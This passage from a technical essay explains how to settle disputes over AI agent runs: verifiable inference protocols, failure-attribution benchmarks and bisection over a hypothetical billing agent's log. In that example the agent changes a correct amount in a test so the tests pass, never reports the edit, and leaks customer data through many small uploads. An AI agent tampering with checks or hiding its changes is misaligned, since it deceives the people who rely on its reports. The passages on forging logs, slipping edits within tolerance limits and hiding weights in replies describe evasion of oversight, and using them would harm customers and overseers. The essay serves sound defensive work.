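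- If the servers disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee looks it up in the design of the network.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it to its source. This is either the agreed checkpoint, in which case only the honest server can supply a valid Merkle proof, or an earlier operator whose output both servers have already accepted.
- If they agree on all this but not on the output, the referee carries out the operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

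The same procedure, applied to one of the billing agent's model calls, would first find the token where the two accounts diverge and then the operator that caused the difference.

Verde only works if honest servers get identical results, so Arun and colleagues also wrote RepOps, a library of operators that produce the same bits on different GPUs. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum of many products. RepOps lets the GPU compute different entries in any order and in parallel, but always adds the terms of each sum in the same order.

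This takes extra time, though it is not clear how much. Arun and colleagues put the overhead for large matrix products below 30 percent in their introduction, but they measured about 35 percent on one GPU and 60 to 70 percent on another. A Llama model with one billion parameters took 58 percent longer to run on an A100, and one with eight billion took 98 percent longer. The version they tested also works only with 32-bit numbers and on a single GPU. The largest models run on many GPUs, so RepOps can't yet make their calls repeatable.

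EigenAI, the service for disputing execution claims, avoids most of the overhead by not requiring results to match across different hardware. Each request specifies the type of GPU, the driver and the software, and EigenAI's kernels always combine subtotals in the same order. Ribeiro Alves and colleagues, who built the service, ran 1,000 prompts on two H100 machines and found no difference in 10,000 runs. The results also matched when they varied the batch size by 20 percent and when they ran other work on the same GPUs. The extra delay was about 1.8 percent.

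EigenAI's committee repeats the entire model call instead of using bisection. This is practical for one call but not for the thousands in a long run, so someone would first have to find the disputed call. Verde needs only one honest server, whereas EigenAI needs honest verifiers to have deposited at least two-thirds of the total money.

Ordinary server software has also begun to offer repeatable calls. The open-source programs vLLM and SGLang each have a mode that fixes the order of addition regardless of batch size. These modes can be slow because they prevent kernels from adapting to the work. Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests together on SGLang when only one needed a repeatable output. The server had to switch the whole batch to the slower kernels, and its throughput fell from 931 tokens a second to 415.

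The LLM-42 system generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels and checks them afterwards. Every few dozen tokens, it recalculates the latest ones in a block of fixed size, so that the kernels always add numbers in the same order. It releases the tokens that match the recalculation. If one doesn't match, LLM-42 discards everything after the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of the requests never needed a correction, and checking a block of tokens takes far less work than generating them one by one.

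This slowdown affects only the requests that need repeatable output. An agent run that might end in a dispute would need repeatable output for every call, but the supplier could still serve its other customers at nearly full speed.

A mode that promises repeatable output may not deliver it. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the modes in vLLM and SGLang by varying four things that should make no difference:

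- which other requests were in the batch;
- how the server divided a long prompt into pieces;
- whether the model generated a text token by token or read the finished text in one pass;
- whether the server reused stored work from an earlier request that began in the same way.

They ran each program with two sets of kernels and compared the full list of logits bit by bit. With the model Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four combinations of program and kernels passed every test. The fourth, which used SGLang, gave the same logits when generating text as when reading it in only 3 of 384 comparisons. With Gemma3-4B, all four combinations failed some comparisons in every category.

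Different logits often lead to the same text, and Qin and colleagues don't regard every mismatch as a bug. But a contract that took a supplier's deposit whenever the logits didn't match could punish an honest supplier for using one of these modes. The difference between generating and reading is a particular problem for a referee, who would rather read the recorded output in one pass than generate it again.

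Vosti is also the name of the server software that Qin and colleagues wrote to close these gaps. It selects its kernels at startup and doesn't change them in response to the workload. It reuses stored work only if the earlier text was identical, token for token. Qin and colleagues produced machine-checked proofs that neither request scheduling nor kernel behaviour can change a request's logits, as long as the compiler works correctly. Vosti matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generated text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's repeatable modes, but more slowly than SGLang's repeatable modes and both programs' ordinary modes.

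The proofs cover one fixed combination of model, software and hardware. They show that Vosti gives the same output every time, but not that this output is the one the model's design prescribes. If the supplier and the referee both ran an engine with the same fault, they would agree on a wrong result.

### Accepting small differences

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a protocol that tolerates limited differences, so each party can run the model on its own hardware with ordinary kernels. The owner publishes commitments to the model's weights, its structure and the error allowed in each operator. A supplier then runs the model and commits to the input and output. The result becomes final after a set period unless somebody repeats the calculation and finds a difference larger than the allowed error.

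TAO has two kinds of limit. The theoretical limit follows from the standard rules for computer arithmetic, under which one addition or multiplication of 32-bit numbers has a relative error of at most *u* = 2⁻²⁴, about six parts in a hundred million. When a processor adds *n* numbers in sequence, the error in the total can't exceed

(*n* − 1)*u* / (1 − (*n* − 1)*u*) × (|*x*₁| + |*x*₂| + … + |*xₙ*|).

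For 4,097 numbers, the factor in front is about 0.00024. Reaching it would take thousands of rounding errors, all in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and a limit of about 4*u*√(*n* − 1) holds with a probability of at least 99.93 percent. For the same sum, this limit is about 0.000015, one-sixteenth as large. TAO normally uses this probabilistic limit.

To set the empirical limit, Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU, and recorded how much every operator's output differed between GPUs. They then tripled the largest differences for safety. In the two language models they tested, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

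To begin a dispute, the proposer cuts the model's list of operators into N consecutive slices and commits to each slice's inputs and outputs. The challenger recalculates the slices and names the first whose output is outside the empirical limits, which means accepting everything before it. The proposer cuts that slice into N smaller ones, and they continue until one operator is left. With two slices per round, a dispute over Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, took 13 rounds. For a smaller model, using 12 or more slices per round reduced the number of rounds from 11 to about 3. The challenger did between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much computation over a whole dispute as it takes to run the model once.

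A proposer loses if their output is outside the theoretical limit, because rounding can't reasonably explain a difference that large. If the output is within that limit, a committee repeats the operation and votes on whether the difference exceeds the tighter empirical limit. Unlike in protocols that need only one honest party, a challenger with a justified complaint can lose this vote if most of the committee is dishonest.

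To test whether the committee is necessary, Yao and colleagues attacked their own system. Their attacker knew the weights and the limits, and used an optimisation method to adjust the numbers inside the network to try to make it choose a different answer. Under the empirical limits, no attack succeeded, even after the researchers loosened the limits threefold. These limits also caused no disputes in 1,000 honest runs. Under the probabilistic theoretical limit alone, up to 2.4 percent of attacks on Qwen3-8B changed the next token. Under the worst-case limit, up to 12.6 percent of attacks succeeded on Qwen3-8B and 58.6 percent on an older model, BERT-large.

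A rate of 2.4 percent, or about one attempt in forty, may be tolerable for a single answer. But the supplier of a long agent run controls hundreds of thousands of tokens and can choose which ones to alter. Changing one token in a command or an amount of money may be enough to do harm. Agent runs therefore need the committee, and the result depends on the committee's honesty.

In normal operation, TAO added only 0.3 percent to the running time of Qwen3-8B, because it uses settings that remove some avoidable variation. Changes in hardware and software are a bigger problem. A new GPU or kernel may produce differences larger than the published limits even when the supplier is honest, so somebody has to repeat the measurements or honest suppliers will face disputes.

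Yao and colleagues tested language models on the choice of a single next token. For longer outputs, they suggest first finding the earliest disputed state and then the operator within it. When two tokens are nearly tied, the choice would follow a rule agreed in advance, such as alphabetical order. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If tokens count as tied when their scores are within 0.001, a gap very close to 0.001 may be a tie on one GPU and not on another.

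Anchuri and colleagues save work by checking the calculation only along a random path from the output back to the input. Every path passes through the late layers, where most of the errors appeared when a server had used the wrong model, and ends at the input, which the server can't alter. They first considered checking numbers chosen at random from the whole network, but many of those checks would have landed where nothing looked wrong. Producing the evidence for the path check takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full cryptographic proof.

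The guarantee covers a server that runs a different model and reports that model's numbers truthfully. Anchuri and colleagues also tried several ways to forge convincing numbers, and all of them failed, but they have no proof that forgery is impossible. With language models, a server could alter the output so subtly that a random path would be unlikely to reveal the change, and they leave this problem open.

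The second protocol, which applies bisection to the competing outputs of two servers, is better suited to disputes. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the model's size. A customer could check random paths in routine audits, which will eventually catch a server that cheats often, and use the two-server protocol when someone contests a particular call.

### Checking the recorded text token by token

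When a referee regenerates an output, one changed token can spoil the comparison for everything after it. The referee can avoid this by feeding the prompt and the whole recorded output to the model in one pass, which yields the logits for every position. At each position, it uses the recorded seed and settings to find which token it would have chosen after the recorded text up to that point. If the record has "fix" where the referee gets "check", the referee notes a mismatch and judges the next token as a continuation of "fix".

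Differences therefore don't build up. If a near-tie between two tokens is resolved differently at token 200 of a 500-token output, a fresh generation could differ in all of the last 301 tokens, while this check may find only one mismatch. The check is also faster than generating the text again, because a GPU can process the tokens of a finished text in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times.

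Token-DiFR measures how far the recorded token falls short of the token the referee would have picked, rather than only counting mismatches. It compares the totals that decide the choice, each of which is a token's logit plus a random number from the shared seed. The shortfall is tiny for a near-tie and large for a token the model would never have chosen. With the same seed, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly between honest parties, and where they differed there were usually only two or three candidates.

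The test is good at detecting suppliers who cut costs on every call, for example by *quantising* the model, which means storing its numbers with less precision. After 300 tokens of output, Token-DiFR almost always detected a model with 4-bit weights. Subtler changes took longer to detect, because a slightly altered model still produces the same token as the original more than 95 percent of the time. The test typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens when the supplier had reduced the precision of only the model's working memory.

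It is weaker evidence about any one token. In an honest output of 500 tokens, up to ten might fail to match, so replacing a single token with one that ranked nearly as high would not stand out. Forging the whole edit at step 2,731 would be much harder, because every token in the forged command would have to rank at or near the top under the recorded seed. The customer should choose that seed before the call, as EigenAI's customers do. Otherwise the supplier could repeat the call with different seeds until the model produced the output the supplier wanted.

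Without a shared seed, the referee can still calculate how probable the recorded tokens were on average. Karvonen and colleagues showed that a cheat can defeat this test by adjusting the temperature of a cheaper model until the average matches what the referee expects.

They also developed a more sensitive test, in which the supplier sends a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal numbers along with its output. It can detect 4-bit weights from two tokens. But the fingerprints show only that the promised model processed the text, not that it generated it. A supplier could invent an output, run the promised model over it and send genuine fingerprints. The test would therefore help a customer who suspects a cheaper model, but not one who suspects a forged log.

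The parties also have to agree on what counts as honest variation. In one comparison, a widely used program for running models differed from the reference software about as much as the version with reduced working memory did. Karvonen and colleagues let users decide whether to accept such a difference. Innocent faults can cause differences just as large. They recall a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and made its models put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. Such a test could catch that bug, but the customer couldn't tell from the result whether the supplier had meant to cheat.

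The check requires the model's weights, so only the owner of a closed model can run it without being given access. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers use it on their own servers to detect an intruder smuggling out the weights by hiding them in ordinary replies. In a dispute with a customer, either the owner would have to give an independent referee access to the weights, or the customer would have to trust the owner's result.

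### What each method leaves open

| Method | What the parties fix in advance | Cost | What a cheat can still do | Can closed models take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verde with RepOps | The model and the order of every addition | 58 to 98 percent more time for Llama models on A100 GPUs, and at least two servers | Nothing, if one server is honest | Only if the owner shares the model with a second server and the referee |
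| EigenAI | The model, the seed, the software and the type of GPU | About 1.8 percent more time, and a full repeat of any disputed call | Win over a large enough share of the committee | Only if the owner lets the committee run the model |
| LLM-42 or Vosti | The model, the settings and the order of addition for each token | LLM-42: depends on how many requests need it. Vosti: slower than ordinary server software | Anything, until somebody repeats the call | Yes, but outsiders can't repeat the call |
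| TAO | The model and the error allowed in each operator | 0.3 percent more time on Qwen3-8B, and about one extra run of the model for a challenger in a dispute | Make changes within the limits, or win over most of the committee | Only with verifiers whom the owner authorises |
| Random path checks | Commitments to the weights and to the numbers computed | Milliseconds to produce the evidence | Use a close imitation, or make a subtle change to the output | Yes, but each check reveals something about the model |
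| Token check with a shared seed | The model, the seed and the method of choosing tokens | One pass over the recorded text | Replace a few tokens with close rivals | Only if the owner runs the check or gives a referee the weights |

The token check is a sensible first step for an agent run. It needs no special kernels, works across different hardware and can cover many calls with little computation. If it flags a suspicious call and the supplier denies cheating, TAO or Verde can narrow the dispute within that call. However, most published tests used models with at most 30 billion parameters, and nobody has yet shown that the methods work as well on the largest models.

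All these methods settle only execution claims. A company that accepts the log but objects to the edit itself still has to find the objectionable step and persuade a referee that the agent should have acted differently.

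## Narrowing the dispute to one step

Suppose the company accepts the billing agent's log as genuine. Discounted invoices are still a cent too high even though every test passes, and nobody has yet identified step 2,731 as the cause. If the run were a program, the company could find the faulty step with twelve hash comparisons. With an agent, each of the twelve checks requires a judgement about a long piece of work, and one wrong judgement can send the search to the wrong part of the run.

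### What the referee asks at the midpoint

In a dispute about a program, the referee checks whether the parties' fingerprints match at the midpoint, which a computer can do with a negligible chance of error. If each fingerprint covers the whole history so far, the result can change only once, from match to mismatch, because histories that differ at one step stay different.

Programmers use the same search to find the change that broke a piece of software. The command `git bisect` tests versions from the project's history, halving the range each time. *Time Travel* (2025) explains that the search is certain to find the breaking change only if every version before it is good and every later version is bad. A test that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same version removes the guarantee.

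The obvious question to ask at the midpoint of an agent's run is whether the work so far is sound. This could mean whether the agent has made any mistake yet. That answer can change only once, but the referee may have to examine thousands of steps to be sure of it. The question could also mean whether the work is in good order now, which the referee can judge from the current state alone, but the answer changes back whenever the agent repairs a mistake.

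Agents often repair their mistakes. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in which human annotators had marked the first mistake, if there was one. The agent still solved the task in 30.5 percent of the runs with a mistake. Coding agents recovered far more often than agents working in a computer terminal, because failing tests revealed errors they had overlooked.

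Suppose the billing agent breaks the currency conversion at step 2,000 and repairs it at step 2,100. At state 2,048, the referee correctly judges that the work is not in good order, so it searches the earlier half of the run. The search ends at step 2,000, a mistake that no longer matters. The referee never looks at step 2,731, even though all its answers were right.

### Twelve judgements in a row

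Now suppose the question has only one switching point, but the referee sometimes answers wrongly. In plain halving, one wrong answer loses the faulty step, because the referee discards the half that contains it and never returns to that half. If each answer is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the search over 4,096 steps succeeds with probability *p*¹².

| Reliability of each answer | Chance of finding the step |
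|---|---|
| 90% | 28% |
| 95% | 54% |
| 99% | 89% |
| 99.6% | 95% |

An early mistake by the referee leaves the search furthest from the fault. If the referee wrongly decides that the fault came before state 2,048 but answers everything else correctly, the search ends at step 2,048, which is 683 steps from the edit. If only the last answer is wrong, the search ends at step 2,732, one step from the edit.

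The early questions are also the hardest, because the first covers 2,048 steps of work and the last only one or two. The referee is therefore least reliable where an error does the most harm. This problem doesn't arise with hashes, which are equally easy to compare however long the history is.

### Asking more than twelve questions

The simplest remedy is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. If each answer is 90 percent reliable, three votes per question raise the overall success rate from 28 to 71 percent but require 36 answers instead of 12. Five votes raise it to 90 percent with 60 answers, and seven raise it to 97 percent with 84.

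Another remedy is to backtrack. Before halving a stretch, the referee rechecks that the work was sound at its start and faulty at its end. If either check fails, an earlier answer was probably wrong, and the referee returns to the previous, longer stretch. The two extra checks per round bring the total to 36 answers, plus any rounds the referee repeats.

Noisy binary search uses the answers better because it never completely discards either half of the steps. The referee keeps a probability for every step and asks each question at the point that splits the total probability in half. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) traces this strategy to Horstein's work on sending a number over an unreliable channel.

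In the billing run, all 4,096 steps start out equally likely to contain the error. The referee asks about state 2,048 and is told that the work up to that point was sound. If answers are 90 percent reliable, the later half now has 90 percent of the probability and the earlier half has 10 percent. The next question is about state 2,958, which divides the probability evenly, rather than state 3,072, the midpoint of the later half. If the first answer was wrong, later answers will gradually move the probability back to the earlier half.

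Singling out one of 4,096 steps takes 12 bits of information. An answer that is wrong a tenth of the time provides only about 0.53 bits, so the search needs roughly 23 answers. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that no strategy that is nearly always right can do substantially better on long searches. The estimate leaves out smaller terms, so a real search of this length would need somewhat more answers.

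Needing twenty-three answers instead of twelve would be a modest increase, but the calculation assumes that the errors are independent. *An Efficient Noisy Binary Search in Graphs via Median Approximation* (2020) states the usual model, in which every answer has the same chance of being wrong, below one half, regardless of what happened before. *Noisy (Binary) Searching* (2021) reviews other models that drop independence but require wrong answers to always stay below a fixed share of the total, again less than half.

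An AI judge may satisfy neither condition, because a passage that misled it once will probably mislead it again. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked several models to find the first mistake in coding runs. GPT-6 Astra, asked three times about each of 20 runs, gave the same answer every time for 19 of them. Yet it named the step that most reduced the agent's chance of success in only 3 of 47 failed runs. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same answer as GPT-6 Astra in 52 of 57 runs, so adding its vote would change little. Judges from different model families disagree more, which makes their votes more useful, but they can still make the same mistakes.

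### How often models find the faulty step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested halving in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* directly on agent logs. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The agents were trying to answer questions that required web searches and reasoning.

Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the *decisive error* in each log. An error is decisive if correcting it and letting the later steps follow from the correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several such errors, the earliest one counts. The experts were initially unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels and settled these by discussion.

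The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same steps by three methods:

- In the all-at-once method, the model reads the complete log and names the step.
- In the step-by-step method, it reads the log in order and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then receives only that half and decides again.

On the 126 short logs, which had at most ten steps, binary search found the decisive error 24.0 percent of the time when the model knew the correct answer to the agents' task and 16.6 percent when it did not. Random guessing would have found it 19.1 percent of the time. The other 58 logs came from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, and had up to 130 steps. Binary search found the error in four of them, or 6.9 percent, compared with 4.2 percent for random guessing. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps,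 all three methods scored close to zero.

The Magentic-One logs average about 52 steps, so narrowing one to a single step by repeated halving takes about six questions. A success rate of 6.9 percent over six questions corresponds to about 64 percent per question, not much better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. At that reliability, a search over 4,096 steps, which takes 12 questions, would succeed about once in 200 attempts.

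Halving didn't save any reading either. It used about 34,700 tokens per long log, while a single reading of the whole log used 17,100. The model reads the full log, then half of it, then a quarter, so the total should approach twice the log's length. Comparing hashes avoids this rereading because a hash is equally short for any amount of history. Step-by-step reading used the most tokens of the three methods, 87,700 per log, and found only slightly more errors than halving. In a hybrid method, the model first read the whole log to name the responsible agent, then looked for the mistake only among that agent's steps. This found 12.3 percent of the errors, the best result with GPT-4o on the long logs, but used about 149,000 tokens per log.

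Newer models have improved these results only slightly. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Binary search averaged 25.1 percent on the short logs and 8.3 percent on the long ones.

The paper's own method, DCFA, did much better, with 44.8 and 20.7 percent. It first has a model list everything that looks wrong, then draws a graph of which steps led to which others. From this graph it picks a suspect step and looks at the connected steps before and after it. For each one, a model estimates how much correcting the run up to that point would improve the result. DCFA is given the right answer to the task, and the corrections are only imagined. A search took about 300 seconds, compared with 25 for halving.

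*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers longer runs, with 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. The agents typically continued for another 48 steps after the error that annotators marked as the root cause. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, binary search found the marked step in 3.4 percent of runs, less often than reading the steps in order or all at once.

The researchers' own method, RCTA, reached 24.1 percent. It summarises the log in segments, uses the summaries to choose suspicious steps and then rereads the original text of those steps. It also retrieves the instructions one agent passed to another, to check whether they already contained the error.

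| Test | All at once | In order | Halving | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short logs, GPT-4o, with / without the correct answer | 12.5 / 13.5% | 25.5 / 15.3% | 24.0 / 16.6% | 25.5 / 16.6% |
| Who&When, long logs, GPT-4o, with / without the correct answer | 5.3 / 3.5% | 7.0 / 8.8% | 6.9 / 6.9% | 12.3% (hybrid, average of both) |
| Who&When, short logs, average of six newer models | 20.8% | 27.7% | 25.1% | 44.8% (DCFA) |
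| Who&When, long logs, average of six newer models | 3.7% | 13.5% | 8.3% | 20.7% (DCFA) |
| LongRCA Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.6% | 5.3% | 3.4% | 24.1% (RCTA) |

Stronger models have the same difficulty. Rahman and colleagues tested six, and the best found the first mistake in 26.8 percent of failed coding runs and 32.3 percent of terminal runs. The models often came close, with GPT-5.5 landing within three steps of the mistake in about half the runs of each kind. Training helped more than size, since Scout, a four-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on labelled runs, located first mistakes more accurately than much larger models.

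These scores warrant some caution because people also disagree about where a run went wrong. In LongRCA Bench, two annotators of the same run chose the same step in only 40.3 percent of cases and chose steps more than 20 apart in 38.1 percent. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports agreement of 0.91 for customer-service style runs averaging 29 steps but 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Some failures also build up over many steps, so choosing any single step is partly arbitrary.

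Benchmark designers can avoid the disagreement by planting the error themselves. Who&When Pro, as *ReCast* (2026) describes it, consists of 12,326 successful runs, each made to fail by inserting one mistake. But planted errors can leave clues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of the collection, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7 percent of the time.

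The most promising methods select a few suspicious steps and examine them closely. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that filtering out irrelevant steps first raised one existing method's accuracy by 8.1 percentage points, to 50.0 percent. However, the more recent *CoLFA* (2026) concludes that such methods use considerably more tokens than a single reading and gain relatively little accuracy.

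### Halving, reading in order or naming the step

A referee who reads the trace in order has an easier question to answer at each step, because the question concerns only that step and what came before. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) shows how a program can answer many of these questions. The system translates a written argument into steps that each state their premises. A program then recalculates the arithmetic and checks that no step relies on something established later. A language model judges only what the program can't check, one step at a time. The model that extracts the facts of the problem isn't given the argument, so it can't adjust the facts to fit.

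The difficulty is the number of steps, because the referee must accept 2,730 harmless steps before it reaches step 2,731 in the billing run. If it wrongly objects to one harmless step in a thousand, it has only a 6.5 percent chance of getting that far. A 95 percent chance would require a false alarm rate of no more than about one in 53,000 steps.

The challenger can also search for the disputed step itself and name it. The referee then makes only one judgement, so a referee who judges single steps correctly 90 percent of the time also decides the dispute correctly 90 percent of the time. The challenger may read the whole trace, use several models or follow its own suspicions, and the referee doesn't have to trust any of these methods.

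| Procedure | Who searches | Judgements needed to reach step 2,731 | Chance that all are right, at 99.9% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | The referee, guided by the parties' answers | 12 | 98.8% |
| Reading in order | The referee | 2,731 | 6.5% |
| Naming the step | The challenger | 1 | 99.9% |

The last column makes halving look better than it is, because halving's early questions are much harder than a question about one step. The comparison also holds only if the challenger has named the right step. On present evidence, a model asked for the exact cause of a failure usually names the wrong one. The billing company has an easier task, because it only needs to find a step that broke its instruction, whether or not that step caused the failure. For example, "At step 2,731, the agent changed a correct amount in a test" would be a valid accusation even if the agent had already lost any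 chance of repairing the software.

False accusations are the main drawback of this procedure. Shen and colleagues also gave their judges ten successful runs. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each reported a mistake in eight of them, while a human annotator reported a mistake in one. If a referee upholds one in ten false accusations, a challenger who makes five against a blameless supplier has a 41 percent chance of winning at least once. The rules therefore have to limit how many steps a challenger can challenge.

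Once both parties have a full trace, halving is often unnecessary even for mechanical comparisons. The parties can exchange all their hashes at once, as Verde's servers do. For 4,096 states, the list is only about 131 kilobytes. Halving remains useful where the list would be too long, as on Arbitrum.

Bisection is also useful when a test is mechanical but slow. Suppose the billing software now miscalculates refunds, and a reliable test for this takes ten minutes. The company can restore the saved files from state 2,048, run the test and keep halving the range from there. Twelve tests take two hours, whereas testing every state would take 28 days. If the agent broke and repaired refunds several times, the search still finds a step that broke them, though possibly not the one that caused the present fault.

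*BISCEPTER* (2026) shows that bisection in ordinary software can take fewer tests when the range is split by probability instead of by number of changes. It uses the history of earlier bugs to estimate where the fault is likely to be. In a search of 172,573 changes for the one that introduced a bug into the compiler GCC, `git bisect` needed 18 tests and BISCEPTER needed ten. Most of the probability was on recent changes, so BISCEPTER's first test left only 1,327 candidates.

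Shen and colleagues applied a similar search to agents by restarting them instead of asking a judge. They restored the state after a given step, let the agent continue several times and counted how often it solved the task. When the success rate fell sharply between two states, they bisected the steps between them to find the one responsible.

This method replaces judgement with a test, but the test is noisy and needs many restarts, an average of 331 for each failed run. The researchers could rebuild only about three-quarters of the runs exactly. In simulations based on their measurements, the method found the exact step 28 percent of the time and came within three steps 47 percent of the time. It also looks for the step where an agent lost its chance of success, which may not be the step where the agent did something it was not allowed to do.

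### Comparing runs by what they claim

The parties can have the agent do the task several times and compare the runs' claims about the same facts, instead of searching one run for a faulty step. Any disagreement gives the referee a specific question to investigate.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VERIHARNESS*, built a system that works this way. It takes ten runs of the same task, and the model that did the task investigates their claims in two separate passes. One pass checks the competing answers against the source files where the runs disagree. The other looks for errors in claims that all the runs share. The model then starts afresh, reviews both sets of findings, chooses the best run and corrects it.

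In the paper's example, the task is to report a company's revenue for 2025. Two runs give 100 million from a draft report, and a third gives 120 million from the final version. The version history shows that the final report replaced the draft, so the minority figure is right. All three runs give the amount in dollars, but the source shows that it should be in euros. Comparing the runs could not reveal this error.

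When Claude Opus 4.8 did professional tasks from banking, law and consulting ten times each, 34 percent of the values on which all ten runs agreed were wrong. Where the runs disagreed, at least one had the right value 74 percent of the time, but the most common value was right only 47 percent of the time, so a majority vote would often have rejected a correct answer.

Across five benchmarks, VeriHarness scored 6.2 points higher than a single run with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.4 points higher with Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the benefit came from choosing among runs that disagreed. With Opus on the professional tasks, this gained 6.1 points over the runs' average, compared with 0.6 when the runs gave the same answer. When the system failed to notice a shared error, it had usually checked a correct intermediate result and missed a later mistake.

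In *Beyond Answer Voting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare claims within written reasoning. Their system, DDRG, has a small model solve a problem three times and turns each solution into a graph of claims, with links showing which claims support which. DDRG matches claims about the same quantity or statement and sends any conflict to a second model, which doesn't see the three final answers. If the second model refutes a claim that the most common answer depends on, and the evidence favours another answer, the first model solves the problem again.

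In one problem, 30 bees leave a hive, 15 return and another 60 leave. The three solutions gave 90, 15 and 75 as the number of bees still outside. The solution that reached 90 added the departures but left out the 15 bees that came back. DDRG found the conflict at that step of the calculation and corrected the answer to 75.

Overall, average accuracy was only slightly higher than with a vote among the same three solutions, rising from 72.09 to 72.74 percent with one model and from 66.17 to 66.58 percent with another. The graph may not matter much. On a sample of 160 questions, the full system answered 118 correctly, compared with 117 for a version without the graph and 116 for a simple vote. VeriHarness gained more, but it had stronger models and files to check the claims against, so the two results don't show which way of matching claims is better.

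For the billing dispute, the company could have the agent repeat the repair ten times and compare the amount each finished test expects. If nine tests expect 89.99 and the disputed one expects 90.00, the referee can look up the pricing rule and calculate the right amount. A search of the saved files then shows that 90.00 first appeared in the test at step 2,731, so the referee doesn't have to judge any of the earlier steps.

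However, repeating the task costs money. Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 runs, or roughly four dollars each, and a run of thousands of steps could cost far more. The comparison would also fail if all ten agents had changed the test to 90.00. The referee would then see no disagreement and would still have to check the amount against the pricing rule to find the error.

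## Faults that no single step contains

Every way of finding the faulty step assumes that there is one. If a program's result is wrong, some step must have failed to follow the transition function. But rules about an agent's conduct often apply to the whole run, and a run can break such a rule even if a referee checking each step separately would accept every one.

### How acceptable steps make an unacceptable run

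Harm can build up from steps that are each acceptable. Suppose the billing agent sends extracts from the error logs to an outside analysis service. Each extract contains a few customers' invoices, which the company would tolerate, but after 400 extracts the service has most of the customer list.

An agent can also fail to do something it should. Suppose the company wants to hear about any change to a test, and the agent never mentions the edit it made at step 2,731. No single later step contains the failure, because the agent could always have reported the change at the next one.

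An agent can carry out a poor plan carefully. It might correct the rounding separately in sixty invoice templates instead of once in the function they all use. Every edit is right, but the company now has sixty copies of the same rule to maintain. A different decision at the start would have prevented this, but the agent may have seen only two templates at that point and chosen sensibly.

When several agents share the work, a task can go undone because no agent is responsible for it. For example, one subagent changes how invoicing software rounds amounts, and another changes how it applies discounts. Each tests its own part, and both parts work as specified, but no agent calculates a complete invoice.

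### Adding a running record to the state

The parties can make the uploads suitable for bisection by adding to the state a running record of whatever the rule depends on, such as the money the agent has spent, the data it has sent out or the permissions it has used. The program around the model updates this record after each step, and the commitment to each state covers the record.

Suppose the company lets the agent send at most 5,000 kilobytes to outside services. The agent uploads 20 kilobytes at every tenth step, which comes to 8,000 kilobytes after 400 uploads. At state 2,048 the recorded total is 4,080 kilobytes, so the referee keeps the later half of the run. At state 3,072 it is 6,140, so the referee keeps the earlier part of that half. After twelve questions, only step 2,510 is left. This step is the 251st upload, which raises the total from 5,000 kilobytes to 5,020. For the one-step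 check, the referee adds 20 to 5,000 and compares the sum with the limit.

The 251st upload is no worse than the 250 before it. Bisection settles the dispute by finding where the agent broke the rule, but it doesn't show which uploads did the most damage. If both parties accept the log, a program can add up all 400 uploads without bisection.

Some totals can fall after rising, so an agent that overspends and then gets a refund may be back under its limit by the next midpoint. The record should therefore include a flag that the program sets at the first violation and never clears.

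Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that keep such a record while a program runs and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. Schneider points out that the program must not be able to alter the record. The rule also has to cover every way of doing what it forbids, and a program may have many ways of sending a message, some well hidden. For example, a record that counted only uploads would miss customer data that the billing agent put into a web search.

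### Rules with a first bad moment

Schneider's analysis builds on a distinction that he and Bowen Alpern had made precise fifteen years earlier in *Defining Liveness* (1985). *Defining Liveness* treats a rule as the set of runs that comply with it. A *safety property* is a rule that some bad thing never happens. Let σ be a whole run and σᵢ its first *i* states. A rule is a safety property if, for every run σ that breaks it, there is some *i* such that every possible continuation of σᵢ also breaks it, so nothing the agent does after that point can make the run comply.

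This gives bisection a question whose answer changes only once. At each midpoint, the referee asks whether it is already too late for the agent to comply. The answer is no at the start, provided the agent could have complied at all, and it never changes back from yes to no. *PASTABench* (2026), a test of systems that monitor agents, uses a similar idea in its labels, which mark both the earliest clear warning in a run and the first round in which harm happens or becomes unavoidable.

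A *liveness property* is a rule that some good thing eventually happens, so every partial run can still go on to comply with it. Alpern and Schneider proved that every rule combines a safety property and a liveness property. In the billing agent's instruction, for example, "make all the tests pass" is a liveness property and "without weakening any test" is a safety property.

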